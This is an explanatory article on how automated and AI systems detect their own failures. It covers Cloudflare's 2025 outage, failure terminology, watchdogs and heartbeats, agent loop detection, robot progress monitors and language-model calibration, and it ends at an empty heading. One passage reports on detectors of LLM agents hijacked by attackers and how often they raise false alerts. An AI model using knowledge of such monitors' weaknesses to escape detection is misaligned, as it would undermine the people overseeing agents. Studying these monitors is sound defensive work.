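# How an AI system can diagnose its own failure: non-function, wrong output and unreliable input

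## Three ways an automated system fails, and the words for them

Self-diagnosis in an automated system means detecting the system's own failures and tracing each one to its cause. Control engineers worked out much of the subject for industrial processes, and computer engineers did so for hardware and software. The same ideas now apply to autonomous vehicles and language models. Any of these systems can fail by stopping, by producing a wrong result, or by working correctly on false data. The three failures can look much alike from the outside, but they need different repairs.

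### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. On 18 November 2025, most of its core traffic stopped flowing. In a post-mortem published the same day, Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to one data file.

The file belonged to Bot Management, a product in which a machine-learning model scores every request to estimate whether a person or an automated program sent it. The model reads a "feature file", a list of the traits it uses for the estimate, which a database query rebuilds every five minutes. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query did not specify which of two databases to use, so after the change it began to return duplicate rows. These pushed the file past 200 features, the most that the software loading it had room for. The file normally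 had about 60.

Cloudflare was then moving its customers from FL, its old proxy engine (the program that handles each request), to a new one, FL2. FL2 hit the limit, crashed and returned error pages. FL returned no errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers with rules that block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors.

The engineers first suspected an attack because the whole network kept recovering and failing again, which internal faults rarely cause. This happened because the permission change was spreading gradually across the database cluster, so each five-minute run produced either a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence, adding to the suspicion. From 11:32 to 13:05 the team worked mainly on Workers KV, a storage service that depends on the proxy, and tried to relieve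 it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They had a good copy in place worldwide at 14:30, and all services were normal at 17:06.

The company's accounts differ on how long this lasted. The text of the post-mortem puts the start at 11:20 and its timeline puts it at 11:28. Either way, the main fix came about three hours later. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing a repeat, gives the duration as approximately two hours and ten minutes.

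### Fault, error and failure

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out the terms that computer engineers use for the chain of events leading to a failure. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the defect or bad condition that causes the error.

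The Cloudflare query had a fault before 11:05 that morning because it had always lacked the filter needed to keep the duplicates out. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant while it causes no error, and the permissions change made this one active. The duplicated rows were the error, and the failure came when FL2 could not load them and visitors got error pages.

Many errors never cause a failure. A later step may overwrite the bad value, or the system may never use it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise allows that an agent (a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools) can make an error and still succeed if a later step offsets it.

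Which defect counts as "the" fault depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The fault was the missing filter if the system is the query, and a bad file from outside if the system is the proxy. Avižienis and colleagues state the general rule that one component's failure is an external fault for the component it serves. They add that an external fault can do harm only through an internal weakness, which they call a vulnerability. FL2 had one because its code did not handle a file that failed to load. In May 2026 Cloudflare said that the November outage and a shorter one in December both involved code that assumed its inputs would always be valid. Bad data and bad processing were both to blame, so repairing only the query would have left the proxy vulnerable to the next malformed file.

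Control engineers use some of these words differently. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a failure as a permanent interruption of a system's ability to perform its function. By that definition the FL engine did not fail, because it kept running even though it scored everyone zero.

### The three kinds of failure

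**Non-function** means that the system, or a part of it, delivers nothing, delivers too late, or makes no progress. A crashed server is a simple example. Another is an agent that repeats the same tool call for an hour, even if its processor is busy.

**Wrong output** means a result that arrives on time and is incorrect or inappropriate to the task. Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, describe a traffic camera in eastern China that reported a driver for holding a phone. The photograph clearly showed him scratching his face. The camera had captured the scene properly and the software misread it. (Chanda and Banerjee themselves file the case under input errors, because the software missed information that was present in the picture. The border is not a sharp one.)

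**Unreliable input** means that data the system depends on is corrupted, false, stale, planted, or unlike what the system was built for. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, a technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong although no single component appears to have failed.

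Although unreliable input is a fault outside the system, the user still sees either a stop or a wrong output. It is worth treating as a separate category because the repair must also be made outside the system. Restarting the maintenance assistant will not fix the problem while the old procedure is still in the library.

Any of these failures may be **silent**, meaning it produces no error signal. (Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled" failure and reserve "silent" for a system that sends nothing at all.) The count of error codes showed FL2's crash at once but did not show FL's zero scores. For agents, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* calls a failure silent when a run that has not solved its task ends on a step that looks correct, so the final state shows no trace of the mistake.

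Systems that write prose can also fail by turning an upstream error into confident, plausible text. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports eight weeks of post-mortems from one agent system in daily use. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new incidents, though they did block 87% from recurring. The best detector was a person reading the output. These results come from a single system, and the percentage may not hold for others, but the pattern makes sense because a test can look only for mistakes its writer has thought of.

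### How one kind causes another

At Cloudflare, wrong output from the database query became unreliable input to the proxy. One version of the proxy then stopped, and the other gave wrong output. Non-function in one part of the company's systems also led to wrong output in another. Cloudflare reports that its email filter became less accurate at detecting spam because it lost access to a source of data on the reputation of internet addresses.

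An agent can go through all three failures in one task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a tool error that leads to a reasoning error when the agent tries to recover, and then to an endless loop. An operator who checks at the end sees an agent making no progress. Restarting the agent will bring back the loop if the tool is still broken.

For this reason Chanda and Banerjee consider processing faults only after ruling out input faults, and output faults only after ruling out both. Input that nobody has validated can show up later as an apparent processing problem, and later still as a bad output. The order is a sensible default, but it assumes there is some way to check the input independently. Methods for telling the three kinds of fault apart differ mostly in where they get that independent information.

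| Kind | Usual symptom | What it is easily mistaken for | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-function | No reply, a time-out, an error page, or the same step over and over | An attack or overload; a long job that is running normally; a dead source upstream | Restart, or switch to a spare |
| Wrong output | A prompt, well-formed result that breaks a rule or contradicts other evidence | Correct processing of false data; a surprising answer that is right | Withhold the output, or pass the case to a person |
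| Unreliable input | One source freezes, jumps or disagrees with the others, and results go wrong with it | A defect in the model or program; a real but rare event | Stop using the source and fall back on other or earlier data |

A wrong diagnosis wastes time and can cause further damage. Restarting a program doesn't help if it will load the same bad file again. Cloudflare's engineers had to stop production of the bad file and put a known good copy into the distribution queue before they forced the proxy to restart. If a car's obstacle detector works but its camera is dirty, withholding the detector's output still leaves every other function that relies on the camera with bad images. The opposite mistake, dropping a good camera because the detector misread its images, removes accurate data and leaves the defect in place.

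Engineers can sometimes reduce the harm from a failure before they diagnose it. At 13:05, half an hour before the team settled on the feature file as the cause, they moved Workers KV and an authentication service to an earlier version of the proxy, where the same fault did less harm.

Withholding an output also has a drawback, since it deliberately turns a wrong output into non-function. Engineers often want this, because a stop is easier to notice than a plausible mistake. Avižienis and colleagues call a system that fails only by halting, to an acceptable extent, "fail-halt" or "fail-stop". For language models, Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system finds its reasoning unsupported and abstains or calls in a person. Stopping is less desirable for a network that carries other people's websites. Cloudflare concluded that its proxy should have let traffic through with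 a passable classification when the bot module failed. Under the rules it reported in 2026, the software rejects a file it cannot read and keeps the old one, or lets the traffic pass if no old one exists.

### Detection, identification and false alarms

Detection means finding that something is wrong, and identification means finding which part or which kind of failure is responsible. IFAC calls this second task isolation, and uses "identification" for working out a fault's size and how it changes over time. Identification can be much harder than detection. According to the timeline in Cloudflare's post-mortem, an automated test detected the outage three minutes after it began, but the engineers needed roughly two more hours to identify the file responsible.

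A monitor, which is a component that watches another component or the whole system for signs of failure, usually does the detection. Even a monitor with no faults of its own can make two kinds of error. Its **false alarm rate** is the share of healthy cases that it flags, and its **miss rate** is the share of failures that it does not flag. A monitor that catches 95% of failures has a miss rate of 5%.

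Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so both rates depend on where the threshold is set. Researchers therefore often report the **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy run. For example, if two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy runs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A monitor that scores at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

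The probability that a particular alarm is real depends on the base rate, which is how common failures are, as well as on the monitor's detection and false alarm rates. Suppose a system fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and its monitor catches 95% of failures with a false alarm rate of 2%. In 100,000 runs there are 100 failures, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 healthy runs, which is 1,998. Of the 2,093 alarms, 95 are real, or about 4.5%.

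The general formula is Bayes' theorem. With p for the share of runs that fail, d for the share of failures caught and f for the false alarm rate:

P(failure | alarm) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Catching every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 4.5% to 4.8%. To make half the alarms real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%. Failure is still about 45 times as likely after an alarm as before it, so an alarm is a good reason to run a second, slower check, but not to shut the system down.

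Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this argument to computer security. He imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them affected by two intrusions. Even if a detector catches all 20, a third of its alarms are false when it wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records. When it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but he drew on studies of operators in power stations and other plants, which suggested that most would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

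His installation was hypothetical, but measurements on language-model agents now show the same effect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) set a detector of failed runs to a false alarm rate of 10%. When 5% of runs failed, a quarter of its alarms were real. When 1% failed, only 6% were. Both figures imply that the detector caught a little under two thirds of the failures.

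A detector with a high AUROC can still raise far more false alerts than true ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The share of its alerts that were real also depended on the harmless runs in the test. It was 11.7% when all of them were ordinary and 3.9% when all were of a kind chosen to be hard to tell from attacks.

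## Detecting that the system has stopped working

A program that has crashed cannot report the crash, so the usual test is to have the program send a regular signal while it is running and have a monitor raise an alarm when the signal stops. Inside one machine, the monitor is usually a watchdog timer. Between machines, the signal is a short message called a heartbeat.

### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a countdown circuit that can reset the computer. Suppose it counts down from 100 milliseconds and the main program takes about 60 milliseconds to run through its loop once. At the end of each pass, the program writes to the circuit to restart the count, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. If the program hangs, the kicks stop, the count reaches zero and the circuit resets the computer. In many designs, the first timeout puts motors and heaters into a safe state or saves a record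 of what went wrong, and a second timeout resets the computer.

A simple watchdog detects only missing kicks. A program that has jumped to the wrong place in its code may skip most of its work and kick far too often, and a simple watchdog will accept every kick. A windowed watchdog accepts a kick only within a set period, for example between 40 and 100 milliseconds after the last one, and treats an early kick as a fault. A question-and-answer watchdog sends the program a changing number, and the program must compute the matching answer and return it in time. A runaway loop that keeps writing the same value will fail this test, and so will a processor that has started making arithmetic errors.

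All three are useless if the kick comes from the wrong part of the program. A programmer may put it in a timer interrupt, a short routine that the hardware runs at fixed intervals whatever the main program is doing. With an interrupt every 10 milliseconds and a simple watchdog, a failure then goes like this:

1. The main program enters an endless loop, perhaps while waiting for a sensor that will never reply.
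2. Within 10 milliseconds the hardware suspends the loop and runs the interrupt routine.
3. The routine kicks the watchdog and hands control back to the endless loop.
4. The same thing happens 100 times a second, so the count never falls much below 90 milliseconds and the reset never comes.

When an interrupt routine kicks the watchdog, the kick should depend on the main program's work. Each task in the main program sets a flag when it finishes, and the routine kicks the watchdog only if every flag is set, then clears them all. If even one task dies, the kicks stop. A window would not detect the dead task, because an interrupt can easily keep to the permitted rhythm. Nor would questions and answers if the interrupt routine works out the answers by itself.

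The right response to a timeout depends on the machine. A restart suits a web server, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that stopping at once can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

### Why silence is ambiguous

Heartbeats apply the same idea across a network. A process sends a message at regular intervals, such as once a second, and the monitor flags it as possibly crashed if nothing arrives within a timeout. But a slow process or network can also delay a heartbeat past the timeout. Suppose the monitor has received nothing between noon and 12:05. The process may have died at noon, or it may be healthy, with congestion delaying its next heartbeat until 12:10. The monitor can't distinguish the two cases, so a rule that declares the process dead at 12:05 is wrong in the second. A longer timeout doesn't remove the problem, because the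 delay could be longer still. If delays have no upper limit, a monitor must either wait forever or sometimes declare a healthy process dead.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of processes in an asynchronous system will reach agreement if even one of them may crash. An asynchronous system has no limit on how long a message or a computing step may take. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) therefore treats failure detectors as inherently unreliable, meaning that their reports about a process may be wrong.

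Chandra and Toueg showed in 1996 that unreliable detectors can still be useful. They described detectors by their completeness, which means eventually suspecting every process that has crashed, and their accuracy, which means not suspecting processes that are working. These correspond roughly to a low miss rate and a low false alarm rate. Either is trivial to achieve alone, by suspecting every process or suspecting none. Chandra and Toueg therefore defined weaker grades of accuracy. One of them allows mistakes for a while, but requires that after some point the detectors never again suspect at least one particular working process. Combined with completeness, this grade is enough for the group to reach agreement, as long as more than half of the processes keep working. In practice, a detector can approach this grade of accuracy by lengthening its timeout whenever a suspected process turns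 out to be alive.

Mistaking a slow system for one that has stopped can also cause a failure. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a service that can handle 300 requests a second. A brief overload delays its replies past the timeout, so the senders treat their requests as lost and send them again. Now 280 original requests and 280 repeats arrive every second, so the service stays overloaded after the original cause has gone.

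### Measuring suspicion

A single timeout forces the same decision on everyone who uses the detector. A program choosing where to send its next small job can afford to give up on a machine early, while a program about to rebuild a lost database should wait. *Robust Failure Detection Architecture for Large Scale Distributed Systems* (2009) had its detectors keep levels of suspicion instead, updated as messages came in. An accrual failure detector gives such a level a statistical meaning. It records the gaps between past heartbeats, fits a probability distribution to them, and computes

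phi = −log10 P(a heartbeat arrives later than now)

P is the probability that a working process would stay silent for longer than the current gap. Each one-point increase in phi means P is ten times smaller.

Suppose the gaps between heartbeats follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 second and a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. A silence of 1.3 seconds is three standard deviations above the mean. A working process exceeds that with probability 0.00135, so phi is about 2.9. At 1.5 seconds, or five standard deviations, the probability is about 0.0000003 and phi is about 6.5. The process sends about 86,400 heartbeats a day, so an application that acts at 1.3 seconds would wrongly suspect a healthy process about 117 times a day. Waiting until 1.5 seconds cuts this to about once in 40 days.

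Phi is not the probability that the process has died, because that also depends on how often the process crashes, for the base-rate reasons in the previous section. If it crashes about once in every million intervals, or roughly every twelve days, a silence of 1.3 seconds is still about 1,350 times more likely to come from a slow process than from a dead one. After 1.5 seconds of silence, the process still has about a 22% chance of being alive.

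Phi also depends heavily on the fitted distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1, the same silence of 1.5 seconds gives a phi of only 1.3. When long pauses are more common than a normal curve implies, as they often are on real networks, phi overstates how unusual a silence is.

### Gray failure

Cloudflare's older proxy kept running throughout its outage while giving every visitor a score of zero, so a heartbeat would have shown nothing wrong. In 2017 Huang and colleagues used the term "gray failure" for cases where a component degrades but failure detectors report it healthy. *When Errors Become Narratives* credits them with identifying it as the failure behind most cloud incidents. It happens because the monitor and the applications that depend on the component have different evidence about it, which Huang and colleagues called "differential observability". For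 example, a server with a faulty processor core may still answer pings. Its health page needs almost no computing, so it loads normally and returns an HTTP success code, while the applications on the server become unbearably slow.

The obvious response is to make the test more like the real work. *Live Forensics for Distributed Storage Systems* (2019) distinguishes three levels of test. A basic heartbeat shows only that a component is up. A service-aware heartbeat comes from a process that first checks whether the service works correctly. The third level uses observations from the clients themselves, which can close the gap between what the monitor detects and what users experience. But client reports cannot reveal a fault until it affects clients, and the same study found that faults not yet visible to clients were among the biggest threats to large storage systems.

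With language-model agents, the monitor may receive a false signal that the system is healthy. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) calls this "fail-plausible". Its detector checks the agent system's output once a day, rather than checking whether the system is running. The detector isn't allowed to change anything, because an earlier audit program that applied its own fixes had caused three incidents.

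A component can even do nothing useful for months without affecting any user. In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report such a case in their own memory system for AI agents. One component was supposed to learn which search settings find the most useful memories. For each setting, it kept an estimate of success that started at 0.5 and should have changed with experience. After 5,657 trials across three data stores, the estimates for all 459 settings were still exactly 0.5, although the trial counters had risen normally and the system had kept returning plausible results.

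The system had also become slower to learn from real feedback. It represented each estimate as a Beta distribution with parameters α and β and mean α/(α + β). A reward r adds r to α and 1 − r to β. Trials with no feedback counted as a reward of 0.5, which adds 0.5 to each parameter. This leaves a mean of 0.5 unchanged but makes the system more confident in it, even though it has received no evidence. Starting from α = β = 1, one real success moves the mean by 0.167. After 200 neutral rewards, both parameters are 101 and the same success moves the mean by only 0.0025.

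The check that exposed this compares each estimate with its starting value once enough trials have accumulated. It tests for the effect the component should have had, whereas the counters recorded only that it ran. It also flags settings with equal numbers of good and bad results, so a flag still needs investigation. The investigation found one defect in how two components fitted together. One labelled sessions with placeholder names, and the other correctly attached no feedback to placeholders. In a controlled test with 120 recalls in each condition, no estimate moved with the defect present, and all 82 estimates in use moved once the sessions had real names. None moved in a third condition, which had real names but no relevant activity by the agent. However, the test used simulated feedback, and the 165 settings in the live system had still not moved when the paper appeared.

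The same system had a health monitor that reported "healthy" for over an hour while semantic search was switched off. The monitor used output that it controlled itself as evidence that search was running. A signal that comes from the mechanism under test cannot show that the mechanism has failed.

### Agents that run without making progress

An agent can respond to every heartbeat and still make no progress. The simplest defence is a limit on steps. According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, stops a run after 25 steps unless the developer changes the setting. A limit caps the number of steps a stuck agent can waste, but it cannot distinguish a stuck agent from one doing a long task. The default would stop an agent that needs 30 steps to finish its task, but would let an agent that has been repeating itself since step 3 continue for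 another 22 steps.

Other rules detect repetition directly. The coding agent in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) runs inside a harness, the ordinary program that calls the model and carries out its tool requests. The harness counts consecutive calls to the same tool with exactly the same arguments. At five, it inserts a reminder into the model's instructions. If the count reaches eight and the calls are failing in the same way, it ends the run and records why. A call to read the next page of a long file has different arguments, so it resets the count. So does any trivial change in the wording of a search, which means an agent can keep repeating nearly the same search without ever triggering the rule.

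*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists four tests for an agent that is running without advancing:

- The harness computes a fingerprint of each action together with its result, and looks for the same fingerprint among the last few steps. This catches exact repetition.
- It converts recent actions into vectors that represent their meaning and flags consecutive steps whose similarity is above 0.95. This catches rewording.
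- It tracks a measure of the task itself, such as the number of software tests that pass, and flags a run in which the measure has not improved for a set number of steps.
- It does the same with the score from a separate program that grades the work so far.

The first two tests need no knowledge of the task, but they can flag legitimate repetition, such as checking every minute whether a long job has finished. The last two measure something closer to what the user wants, but someone must define progress in advance. That is hard for open-ended research, where an hour of reading may produce nothing measurable. *AgentLoop* (2026) argues that existing controls do not reliably separate necessary exploration from repetition. It proposes asking, before each new round, whether another tool call is likely to fill a gap in the evidence or resolve a conflict. None of these tests catches an agent that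 stops early and claims to have finished.

Some endless loops can be found in an agent's source code before it runs. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a tool that searches the code for cycles that can keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. In 6,549 public code repositories, it reported 74 suspected loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. This shows that the tool's reports are usually right, but not how many loops it missed. The tool also doesn't cover agents that fail to progress for reasons that only the text they produce would reveal.

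The frameworks behind these projects generally provide limits, but developers leave them out, set them too high, or put them around the wrong part of the program. In one example from Hou and colleagues, the code keeps calling the model as long as the model's reply contains a request for a web search, so only the model's output can end the loop.

That loop also adds each request and its result to the message history, and sends the whole history back on the next call. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can process at once. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens (word fragments), the task starts with 10,000, and each turn adds 2,000. The window is full after 95 turns, and the next call will fail unless the harness shortens the history first. Shortening can remove the record of what the agent has already tried, so the agent may try it again. The harness can count tokens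 to predict when the window will fill. To detect repetition across a shortened history, it must keep its own log of actions outside the model's context.

### Progress monitors for robots

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) measured how well progress monitors work on learned robot policies, which are programs that turn camera images into movements. It separated erratic failures, in which the robot's plan keeps changing, from failures of progress, in which the robot steadily does something that will not complete the task, such as standing still.

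To detect erratic behaviour, a monitor compares successive plans. The policy predicts a sequence of movements, carries out the first few, and then predicts again, so two successive plans overlap in time. The monitor samples many plans at each step, measures how much they differ from the previous step's plans over the overlap, and adds up the differences during the run. It raises an alarm when the total passes the level that 95% of successful runs stay below. A vision-language model checks for failures of progress, using a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time allowed.

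On tests designed to produce mainly failures of progress, comparing plans caught only 44% of failures. Adding the video model raised this to 93%, while the false alarm rate rose by 7%. The video was essential because when the model (GPT-4o) received a single image instead, it flagged every run of one simulated task, including the successful ones. On a real robot pushing a chair, the combined monitor caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs, which is encouraging but a very small sample. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is acceptable when a robot has stalled but far too slow when it is about to hit something.

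A faster approach is to read progress from inside the policy. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, used π0.5, an open model that controls robots from images and written instructions. They fitted a linear formula that estimates the fraction of a run still to come from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an action. The formula needs only successful runs to learn from, because at time t in a run of length T the correct answer is simply 1 − t/T. In use, the monitor compares the estimate with the schedule of an average successful run of length μ:

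score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ)

If successful runs average 20 seconds and the estimate is 0.6 after 15 seconds, the score is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. The robot is well behind schedule, and the monitor raises an alarm if 0.35 is above its threshold. It never raises one when the robot is ahead of schedule.

The simulated test used 600 runs of six tasks, and half of the runs failed. It included SAFE, a 2025 monitor that learns from activations and labelled failures, and Robometer, a 2026 vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that estimates progress from video.

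| Monitor | Learned from failed runs? | Time per check | AUROC over whole runs | Failures caught by the end, at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 0.026 ms | 0.909 | 64% |
| SAFE, current step only | Yes | 0.12 ms | 0.930 | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory of earlier steps | Yes | 0.18 ms | 0.923 | 72% |
| Robometer, as supplied | Yes | 550 ms | 0.779 | 33% |
| Robometer, further trained on these tasks | Yes | 550 ms | 0.922 | 72% |
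| Plan comparison from 2024, without video | No | 0.40 ms | 0.477 | Not given |

The probe performs almost as well as monitors trained on failures, and it takes a tiny fraction of the computing time a video model needs. But at the 5% false alarm rate, it had caught only 19% of failures by halfway through a run. If one run in ten fails, about 59% of its alarms by the end of a run would be real. The 2024 plan comparison scored near chance, which fits its known weakness on steady failures, although the policy and tasks here were also different.

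The evidence from physical robots is weaker. Over 120 runs on a robot arm, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues report that the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.78 for judging individual moments, the highest of any monitor they tried. But the six task scores they list for the probe have a simple average of only 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.76 for FAIL-Detect, a 2025 monitor that flags unusual activations, though the paper reports 0.69. The probe did worst on the task of pouring coffee beans without spilling them, with an AUROC of 0.26, well below chance. The researchers suggest that a spill can follow from normal movements and takes up only a small part of the image. A robot can also finish pouring on schedule despite a spill, so catching that failure requires checking the result.

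## Detecting wrong outputs from the model's own uncertainty

The surest way to find a wrong answer is to check it against a test, a rule or another source, but often none is available. The model's own uncertainty still provides some evidence, because it tends to be higher when the answer is wrong. A monitor can estimate a language model's uncertainty from the probabilities the model computes for its words, a confidence figure it outputs when prompted, the variation among its answers when the same question is repeated, or its internal activations.

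### Output probabilities and calibration

A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Long answers have tiny products even when every token was likely, so monitors often use the geometric average of the token probabilities, which here is about 0.71. The model already computes the token probabilities when it generates text, but some providers of commercial models don't release them.

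Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model may split probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", although all three give the same answer. It can therefore look unsure of a fact only because there are many ways to phrase it.

A model is **calibrated** when its confidence matches its success rate. Of all the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% are right, and the same holds at every other level. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with these results:

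| Confidence | Questions | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40 | 38 | 95% | 4 points |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 15 points |
| 90% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 30 points |
| 80% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 40 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions at each level:

ECE = 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.161

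This model is overconfident by 16 percentage points on average. Its confidence still ranks the answers well, so an engineer with enough marked answers can recalibrate it, for example by reading "90%" as 60%. A model that gives 78% confidence to every question would be perfectly calibrated on these 100 questions, since 78 of its answers are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and recalibration could not improve that. Researchers therefore report both calibration and AUROC, or the Brier score, which depends on both. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, so lower is better.

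Later training can worsen a model's calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that earn a reward.

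### Selective answering

In **selective answering**, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise declines or passes the question to a person. The model in the table gets 22 of 100 questions wrong if it answers them all. Declining the 10 questions it is least confident about leaves 16 errors in 90 answers, or 18%. Declining 30 leaves 8 in 70, or 11%. Declining 60 leaves 2 in 40, or 5%, but the model would have answered 40 of those 60 questions correctly.

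These error rates depend only on how the answers are ranked, but poor calibration makes it hard to choose the threshold. An operator who accepts every answer with at least 90% confidence would expect at most one in ten to be wrong, but nearly one in five would be wrong.

Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models the names of 200 invented species, with a prompt that allowed the reply "NA". About a third of the 11,399 replies claimed some knowledge of the species. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, a much older and smaller model. A program that always replied "NA" would have scored perfectly, so the test doesn't show whether a model answers when it can.

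### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens, but the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, so it may not match the model's success rate. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a score from 90 to 100. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers over more confidence levels.

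Some older models hardly varied their confidence. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables and found calibration errors between 0.23 and 0.30. AUROC ranged from 0.52 for GPT-4o to 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o's calibration error and Brier score were both 0.234, which is what a model would get by reporting 100% confidence in every answer and being wrong 23.4% of the time.

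Other tests found better calibration. On logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. At its highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008. Gemini 3 had the second-best performance on the proofs but a calibration error of 0.27, while Claude Opus 4.5 was far better calibrated but only 41% accurate. Brier scores on *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private set of multiple-choice questions, ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was underconfident, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. *ConfidenceBench* also found newer models are not always better calibrated, so an operator who replaces a model needs to measure calibration again before keeping the old threshold.

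### Agreement between repeated samples

If a model has no firm basis for an answer, asking again may produce a different one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. A model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, although the question was identical. They call answers that are both wrong and arbitrary in this way confabulations. **Semantic entropy** measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning, ignoring differences in wording:

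1. The monitor puts the same question to the model ten times, with random sampling switched on.
2. A second language model compares the answers. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. The monitor groups the answers by meaning, finds the share p of the samples in each group, and computes −Σ p ln p.

Suppose six answers share one meaning, three share another and one stands alone. Then

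semantic entropy = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For ten answers, it ranges from 0, when they all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when each has a different meaning. A fuller version weights each answer by its token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simply counting the answers with each meaning works about as well.

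"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested semantic entropy on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions ranging from trivia to arithmetic. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for finding wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the wording alone and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations. For longer text, the paper split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, turned each claim into questions, and measured how much new answers to those questions varied.

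This method requires generating ten answers instead of one, then comparing them. It can also group answers incorrectly. When some answers gave a launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

### Probes on internal activations

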